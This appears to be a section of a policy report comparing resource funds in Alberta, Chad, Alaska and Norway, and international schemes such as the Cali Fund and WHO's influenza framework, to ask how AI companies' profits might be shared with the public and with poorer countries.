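Alberta started its Heritage Savings Trust Fund with $1.5 billion from the general budget and a rule that the fund would receive 30 per cent of the province's revenue from oil, gas and other non-renewable resources. That share came to $620 million in the first year, according to the Government of Alberta's *Heritage Fund*. Besides saving, the fund paid for parks and hospitals, invested in local companies and lent $1.9 billion to other provinces, which repaid it in full.

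A recession in the early 1980s put pressure on the province's budget. According to the Government of Alberta's *The Evolution of Alberta’s Fiscal and Savings Policies, 1976 to Present* (2012), the government began spending the fund's investment income in 1982 instead of leaving it to grow, cut deposits from 30 to 15 per cent of resource revenue in 1983, and ended them in 1987. In the 1985–86 budget year, the 15 per cent came to $685 million, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Alberta Heritage Savings Trust Fund*, so the cut reduced that year's deposits by about the same amount.

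The fund then grew only from $12.7 billion in 1987 to $14.2 billion in 2011, according to BOE Report's *Report chastises Alberta for not pumping resource money into savings fund* (2013). Prices rose by about 75 per cent over those years, so the fund lost more than a third of its buying power. The Fraser Institute's *Reforming Alberta's Heritage Fund* blames both the missing deposits and the habit of withdrawing most of the income. In some years the province withdrew more than the fund had earned, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Alberta squandered the Heritage Fund*.

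Albertans still benefited. About $30 billion of the fund's income went into the provincial budget over three decades, where it paid for services and kept taxes down. The province shared its oil wealth with the people living there at the time but broke its promise to save part of it for later residents, who had no vote in 1987.

Public support was not enough to restart regular deposits. When the government asked Albertans about the fund's future in 1995, more than 50,000 replied, and they wanted to keep it for future generations. The government gave the fund a narrower mandate and later let it keep some income to offset inflation. But from 2005 it made only occasional deposits from budget surpluses, and it did not restore the 30 per cent rule.

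### Chad wrote its law for a lender

Chad's oil was worth little without a pipeline of about 1,000 kilometres through Cameroon to the sea. A group of oil companies led by Exxon was ready to build it, but Exxon said it would not go ahead without the World Bank, according to *Petroleum blues* (Gould and Winters, 2012). The companies wanted protection against having their investment seized. The Bank wanted the oil money to reduce poverty, so it made its support conditional on a law about how Chad would spend the money.

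Chad passed the law in 1999. The oil companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an account in London that the Bank could freeze. After debt payments, each $100 of royalties would be divided as follows:

- $10 for a Future Generations Fund
- $4.50 for the region that produced the oil
- $72 for priorities such as health, education and roads
- $13.50 for the government to spend as it liked.

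A nine-member committee, with four members from outside the government, had to approve spending on the priorities. The law did not cover taxes on the oil companies, and these taxes later became a substantial part of Chad's oil revenue.

President Idriss Déby soon gained influence over the committee. According to Gould and Winters, he put his brother-in-law in charge of the central bank and chose a new head of the supreme court, each of which had one seat. His supporters already controlled parliament, which had two. The committee still published a report in 2004 criticizing overpricing and contracts awarded without competition, but it had no power to make the government act.

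Oil began to flow in July 2003, earlier than planned, and its price rose sharply. Revenue for Chad's government grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90 per cent of it from oil, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). On 29 December 2005 Chad rewrote the law. It abolished the Future Generations Fund, spent the $36 million in it and added security to the list of priorities.

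The Bank suspended its payments to Chad a week later and froze the London account. Chad threatened to halt its oil exports, and the Bank backed down three days before the deadline, as Mekay (2006) reported for the news agency IPS. In a new agreement that July, the Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund, and Chad promised to devote 70 per cent of its whole budget to the priorities, though it devoted only about 58 per cent in 2007.

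In September 2008 Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed on the oil loans, at the World Bank's request, and the Bank left the country's oil sector. By then the sum was about 12 days of government revenue. According to the International Crisis Group, the Bank would otherwise have faced a long and uncertain dispute, and the European Union later settled a similar dispute with Chad by accepting repayment too.

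The evaluators concluded that the programme had failed to reduce poverty or improve government, mainly because Chad's leaders were never committed to it. They also thought Chad spent more on the priorities than it would have without the Bank. Some of that money bought little, because construction costs were far above normal and the government did not pay to run some of the new buildings. *Betting on oil* goes further and argues that outsiders who try to improve government in undemocratic states may do more harm than good.

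Chad's government blamed the war for its spending on weapons. Rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008, and a government that might fall within weeks would probably break almost any rule against buying weapons. But Chad's government had already spent part of a $25 million signing bonus on weapons in 2000, and Gould and Winters argue that competition for the oil money helped to restart the fighting.

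### Why terms change once the money is spent

Political economists call a deal that weakens in this way an obsolescing bargain. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how a government offers a foreign company good terms to attract its investment, then demands more once the company can no longer withdraw it.

Suppose an oil company can spend $1 billion on wells that will produce $300 million of oil a year and cost $50 million a year to run. It will drill only if it can keep $150 million a year after running costs, which leaves at most $100 million for the government. Once the wells exist, the company would rather keep $1 million a year than abandon them, so the government can raise its demand to almost $250 million without stopping production, although other companies may then refuse to drill new wells.

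*An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters, 2017) applies the theory to the World Bank as well as the oil companies. The Bank had influence because it could delay the pipeline. It supplied only about 5 per cent of the eventual cost, and once the pipeline was finished Chad no longer needed its approval. The evaluators thought the high oil price would have got the pipeline built without the Bank within another year or two, so even the Bank's early influence depended on Chad not wanting to wait.

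Companies can sometimes protect themselves from government action. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes two American copper companies that Chile nationalised in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances at home and abroad and received almost full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. In Canada, oil companies defeated a national energy programme by moving their rigs abroad, cancelling investments and getting help from the US government.

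The theory has a weaker record outside mining and oil. Eden and her co-authors cite studies in which manufacturers, especially in high technology, kept their original terms because the host country also wanted their future products. Foreign car companies in Mexico even gained bargaining power after they arrived, because local suppliers came to depend on them and the government wanted more of their technology.

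### What made some promises last

| Promise | Legal basis | Who could change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's principal | State constitution | Voters | The state has kept it invested |
| Alaska's dividend | Ordinary law | Governor and legislature, in every budget | The governor halved it in 2016 |
| Norway's spending limit | Political guideline | Government and parliament | The government tightened it |
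| Alberta's deposits | Ordinary law | Provincial legislature | The province halved them, then ended them |
| Chad's spending rules | Ordinary law and loan agreements | Government, at the risk of losing loans | The government rewrote them |

Alaska provides the clearest evidence that constitutional protection matters. When politicians there faced budget problems, they cut the dividend but left alone the principal, which the constitution protects. A governor can't spend the principal to cover one bad year, because voters would first have to approve a constitutional amendment.

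Norway did not need constitutional protection for its spending limit, which has the weakest legal basis in the table. One explanation is that high taxes let the government finance most public services without spending all the oil revenue. Alaska has no income tax or state sales tax, and Alberta has no provincial sales tax, so their politicians had to choose between using the oil money and asking voters for new taxes. Four cases are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as broader agreement among Norway's parties.

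Recipients who vote can defend a payment, but they also want schools and low taxes. The 2025 dividend cost Alaska more than any department except education and health. Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, including 2026. This pattern suggests that voters influence the payment, though their influence makes it rise and fall with the electoral calendar. Future Albertans and the beneficiaries of Chad's Future Generations Fund could not vote, and they were among the first to lose their shares.

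Separate managers protect a fund's investments from interference, but they can't make a government deposit money. Published accounts can't either. Alberta published regular reports on a fund that was barely growing, and Chad's committee published criticisms that changed nothing. Accounts help only when their readers can punish a broken promise, as voters in Norway can.

Spreading the power to change the rules may work better. According to the Hoover Institution, changing the law that governs Canada's national pension fund requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. In the US, Congress alone controlled the large reserve that the Social Security Act of 1935 was meant to build. Within four years, Congress had largely abandoned that plan and was moving towards paying pensions out of current contributions.

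Outside enforcement failed in Chad because the Bank's power shrank as the oil revenue grew. A loan gives the lender influence only while the borrower needs the money or cannot repay it. If the Bank had instead owned a share of the oil revenue, its claim would have grown with the price of oil. Chad could still have refused to honour that claim, but it could not have ended the arrangement by paying the Bank 12 days' revenue.

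### Does the comparison with AI hold?

In all four places, the government already owned most of the oil or had a legal right to a large part of the revenue. Alaska's 25 per cent rule reserved money the state was going to receive anyway, so no private owner lost anything. AI companies belong to private shareholders, so the American AI funds proposed in 2026 would first have to obtain shares or money from them, which is much harder, politically and legally, than deciding to save.

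Oil also stays where it is until someone pumps it out. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and they continue to invest partly because they can't extract that oil anywhere else and partly because the state bears a similar share of their costs through the tax system. An AI developer facing the same rate could train its next model in another country, although moving would not be easy because the developer would need specialised staff, huge supplies of electricity and chips that the US government can stop it from exporting.

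The Hoover Institution adds that AI is not a natural resource, because its value depends on continuing innovation by companies in competitive markets. An oil field that a government taxes too heavily will still be there in 20 years, but a neglected AI model may be worthless in two. Royalties are also paid in cash, whereas technology companies pay very small dividends, as Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism*.

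These differences affect when a government should negotiate. A government with oil can often improve its terms after the companies have invested. With AI, evidence from high-technology industries suggests that the government's position could get worse. A data centre is hard to move, but its chips become outdated within a few years, and a government that took all the profit from one generation of chips would probably not get the next. If hospitals, banks and the army also came to depend on one developer's models, that developer could demand better terms, as the car companies in Mexico did. A government that wants a share therefore has good reason to agree on it early, while developers still need permits, electricity and public contracts.

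The obsolescing bargain also explains why some data contributors lose bargaining power. A publisher has less leverage over a lab that has already copied its archive, just as an oil company has less leverage over a host government once it has drilled its wells.

Lessons from oil and mineral funds about what happens to money after a government receives it also apply to an AI fund, because they do not depend on where the money came from. Alaska's experience shows that protecting a fund's capital does not guarantee its payments, so an AI fund would need a separate rule for each. Averaging the fund's value over five years, as Alaska now does, would smooth payments more than the one-year average in Sanders's bill. A fund could also copy Norway by investing in companies around the world, so that its income did not depend on the industry that funded it.

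Chad's experience suggests that AI companies' promises may not last either. A company may accept conditions on a government loan while it is short of cash, then repay the loan to escape the conditions as soon as it becomes rich. Investors' demands for better terms helped end OpenAI's profit cap before any windfall arrived.

### Are AI profits like rent from land or spectrum?

Some economists would treat part of AI's profits like income from land or radio spectrum. Spectrum is the closer comparison, because mobile phone companies invest heavily and still pay the public for something scarce. Suppose a licence to use certain frequencies would let a phone company earn $10 billion more than it needs to cover its costs and reward its investors. If several equally capable companies bid, the price should approach $10 billion. The government collects this rent before anyone builds a network, so it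 has no need to break a promise later.

Auctioning radio frequencies works because two companies using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, so somebody has to ration it. Companies can train similar AI models without interfering with each other, so the right to train them isn't naturally scarce. A government could make it scarce by auctioning licences to only three developers, but much of the money would come from customers, who would pay higher prices because of reduced competition. Limiting the number of developers might be justified on safety grounds, but it would be an expensive way to raise revenue.

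The comparison works better for some of the resources developers use. Good sites with a large electricity connection are scarce, and so are some public datasets, such as a national health service's records, if the government allows only a few companies to use them. A state could auction access to these without taking anyone's shares, and put a quarter of the proceeds into a permanent fund, as Alaska does with its oil royalties.

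Such auctions would capture only part of the gains. If a site saved a developer $200 million a year compared with the next best one, the developer would pay at most that much a year for it, even if the models it trained there earned $100 billion. Most of the remaining profit would come from chips, research and a lead over rivals, which no government owned to begin with.

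## How could people in countries without leading AI companies get a share?

A government can auction a data centre site or tax a company's profits only if the site or company is in its jurisdiction. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists the US and China as the main countries whose companies were building the most advanced models at the start of 2025. People in other countries supplied much of the text those models learned from and do much of the labelling, but national wealth funds would pay only their own citizens. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI governance has no systematic way to include the billions of people who could miss out.

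Some people in these countries could also lose their jobs. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, warns that if machines become cheaper than even the lowest-paid workers, companies may bring work home from countries that depend on export jobs. She cites a PwC forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Only $1.7 trillion of that would be in Global South countries other than China, which together have about two thirds of the world's people. The forecast dates from 2017, so it is a rough guide at best.

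### A dividend for everyone

Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's wealth. She proposes an international fund that would hold claims on that wealth and pay individuals regularly, starting in the poorest communities and expanding as the fund grew. Cash is useful to almost anyone, because a farmer can spend it on seed and a parent on school fees. A global dividend also fits the common-inheritance argument better than a national one, since people in every country added to human knowledge.

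A global fund could pay each recipient much more if it started with the poorest people. Suppose the fund owned the half of the AI companies that Sanders's bill would give to the American public. An annual payout of $350 billion would give each person in the world about $43. If the fund paid only the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get $500, which is more than two fifths of the average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income group. With a 5 per cent stake, the fund could pay them $50 each.

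Nobody has to pay into such a fund, and Yelizarova acknowledges problems with every source of money she considers. Companies can move or hide the profits that a voluntary pledge covers. Buying shares early means guessing which companies will make the money. A charge on businesses that replace staff with AI would work only if AI developers cut off customers who refused to pay. Governments could tax AI and send the proceeds abroad, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

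Yelizarova hopes that a crisis would change the politics, as the Depression and the Second World War did before 44 countries designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 1944. But those institutions are a weak precedent for permanent payments to people in other countries, because they mainly lend to governments and the countries that pay in most have the most votes.

A fund would also have to stop people from selling their claims too cheaply. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them to brokers for very little. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians avoids this by paying members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from its casino business and keeping children's money in trust until they are adults.

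### Computing power and models instead of cash

Rich countries may be more willing to share technology than money, because sharing technology can win them customers and allies. Dennis and colleagues suggest a shared pool of computing power, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, or subsidised cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Local developers could then build tools for languages, crops and diseases that large companies neglect.

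However, a donor that provides cloud computing can put pressure on the recipient by threatening to switch it off. Computing power is also little use without engineers, data and a reliable internet connection, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Free access to a $20-a-month chatbot would be worth $240 a year on paper, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country, but many families there would rather have a much smaller sum in cash.

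Companies may provide some of this access without any scheme. Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that subscriptions to the leading models cost the same everywhere. But in August of that year, OpenAI launched a plan in India for 399 rupees (about $4.60) a month.

Open-weight models are harder to take away, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Users in more than 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 without needing a treaty. But a developer also cannot recall a model that turns out to help people make weapons, and it can stop releasing new models at any time. Open-weight models also reduce the profits that would pay for a dividend. In the $100 task example, a good open-weight rival left the user with most of the surplus and the developer with nothing to share. A business in Lagos that buys AI benefits from this, but a translator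 there who has lost her customers to AI does not.

### Taxing AI where people use it

Countries could instead tax AI companies on what they sell to local users, wherever the companies are based. Several countries already have digital services taxes of this kind, often at about 3 per cent of revenue. Governments already have the power to impose such a tax, and a company cannot avoid it by recording its profits elsewhere.

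A tax on AI companies' local revenue would raise very little in the poorest countries. If a country of 50 million people accounted for 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at the late-2026 pace, a 3 per cent tax would bring in about $3.2 million a year, or 6 cents a person. Companies might also pass the tax on to their customers.

Even rich countries have struggled to keep digital services taxes. Canada dropped its 3 per cent tax in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Governments are negotiating rules for taxing cross-border services under a new UN tax convention, but the United States walked out of those talks in February 2025.

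### Seabed minerals: generous terms that never paid out

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, "the common heritage of mankind". A new International Seabed Authority would license mining and share the proceeds. Under one payment option, a mining company would pay 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that. Companies would also have to offer their technology, on commercial terms, to the Authority's own mining enterprise.

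The United States refused to sign, and almost no rich industrial country joined. In 1994 governments agreed to drop the fixed rates, the duty to transfer technology and the obligation to finance the enterprise's first mine. Most rich countries then joined, though the United States still did not. Nobody had yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the poorer countries gave up these terms before they had earned anything from them.

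By the end of 2025 the Authority had still not agreed on rules for commercial mining and had collected no royalties. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. The Authority can deny a company an internationally recognised right to a site, which matters to lenders and buyers, but it cannot physically keep the company away from the minerals.

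### The Cali Fund: $7,085 from three companies

Companies that develop drugs, cosmetics and seeds use genetic sequences from plants, animals and microbes, which they can download from free databases. In 2024 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) created the Cali Fund to collect a share of the resulting income. They ask these companies to contribute 1 per cent of their profit or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. At least half the money is for indigenous peoples and local communities.

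The UN biodiversity fund's designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085 from three companies, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). For the fund's first year, the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) lists one deposit of $1,000, from the British firm TierraViva AI, which left $997 after interest and fees.

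Payment is voluntary, so a company that pays is at a disadvantage against rivals that do not. An adviser at the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that no country had passed or was even discussing a law to encourage contributions. The drug industry says the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data. Companies also fear paying twice if individual countries do not recognise the fund's certificates.

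Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries agreed on all the major texts at their October 2026 meeting in Armenia. The president's draft on the fund, the CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, kept the rates "indicative" and proposed a working group that would report to the next meeting, in 2028. The draft would let the fund start spending earlier if the fund reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

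### Why influenza samples bring in more

In 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu in protest at unequal access to vaccines, as The Brussels Times' *Open access or open extraction* recounts. Five years later the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share virus samples through a WHO network of laboratories, and the manufacturers that use the network together pay $28 million a year. WHO also signs contracts in which recipients of samples promise vaccines, drugs or other help in a pandemic.

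WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* puts the payments so far at $350 million, almost 50,000 times what the Cali Fund has raised. More than 100 contracts have secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

Flu viruses keep changing, so manufacturers keep needing new samples. WHO also knows whom to charge. Its *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* says that WHO sends an annual questionnaire to companies and institutions that research influenza and to everyone listed in its tracking system as a recipient of potential pandemic virus samples. The payments are also small for an industry with billions of dollars in sales.

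The vaccine promises are less certain than the cash, because no influenza pandemic has tested them. Manufacturers would have to keep them just when rich countries were competing for the same doses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought far more vaccine than they needed. *'Equity' in the Pandemic Treaty* (Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of exchange a "false hope" for fair access. Even if every manufacturer kept its promise, 11 per cent of production would be far less than poorer countries' share of the world's population.

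Extending the exchange to other dangerous pathogens has proved difficult. In May 2026 governments gave themselves another year to agree on terms (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*), and they were still negotiating in November (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that countries cannot rely on withholding samples as leverage, because a manufacturer can often get the pathogen elsewhere, and that tracking who used which sequence may be impractical. The South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, argued in April that the terms cannot oblige countries to share samples while letting companies choose whether to share the benefits.

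| Arrangement | What contributors can withhold | How companies could manage without it | Money collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed rules | Internationally recognised mining rights | Mine under their own country's law, with a less secure claim | No royalties by the end of 2025 |
| Cali Fund | Specimens of species that nobody has sequenced | Use the sequences in free databases | $7,085 by October 2026 |
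| Influenza framework | Samples of new viruses | Find another source, or rebuild the virus from a published sequence | $350 million in 15 years |

### What could countries withhold from AI companies?

Countries can no longer withhold text that developers have already copied from the web, just as they can't withhold genetic sequences that are already in free databases. They have more leverage with new data that is hard to find elsewhere. A health service with unusually complete records of a rare disease could ask for payment or free use of the resulting model, but a country whose workers label ordinary photographs could not ask for much, since a lab can hire people elsewhere. No network like WHO's collects new data for training AI from many countries and requires every user to sign a contract.

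Minerals give a few countries power, but rarely over AI companies. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price more than doubled after the country suspended exports in February 2025 and later limited them. The buyers who paid more were mainly battery makers. China has much stronger leverage because it refines most of the gallium and rare earths that chip and electronics makers need, but it already has leading AI companies. Cheap electricity can attract data centres, as it has in the United Arab Emirates, which could also offer billions of dollars in investment. A poorer country that asked for too much would lose the project to another site.

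Controlling access to customers is a more promising way for these countries to get a share. KEI's *De-linking equitable sharing of Pandemic production obligations from access to PABS materials* proposes that governments require a manufacturer to sign a binding agreement with WHO on access before it can register or sell pandemic products. Nobody would have to prove which pathogen sample the manufacturer had used. A group of countries could similarly require AI companies to pay into a common fund before selling to businesses and governments there, without tracing whose writing trained each model.

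How much these countries could charge an AI company for access to their markets depends on their alternatives. Suppose a company earns $300 million a year in a regional bloc, whose users gain $1 billion from its service. If they have no substitute, shutting the company out would hurt the bloc far more than the company, so the threat to do so is weak. If an open-weight model would give them $900 million of that benefit, the bloc would lose only $100 million by refusing. The two sides would then together gain $400 million from a deal. Nash's bargaining solution gives each side half of that gain, so the company would pay the bloc $100 million and keep $200 million.

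Small countries would have to bargain together, as the two archives did, because a company would lose little by leaving any one of them. They would also need to withstand pressure from the company's home government, which Canada could not do over its digital tax. A bloc that depended on American chips, aid or export markets might lose more than $100 million by insisting on payment.
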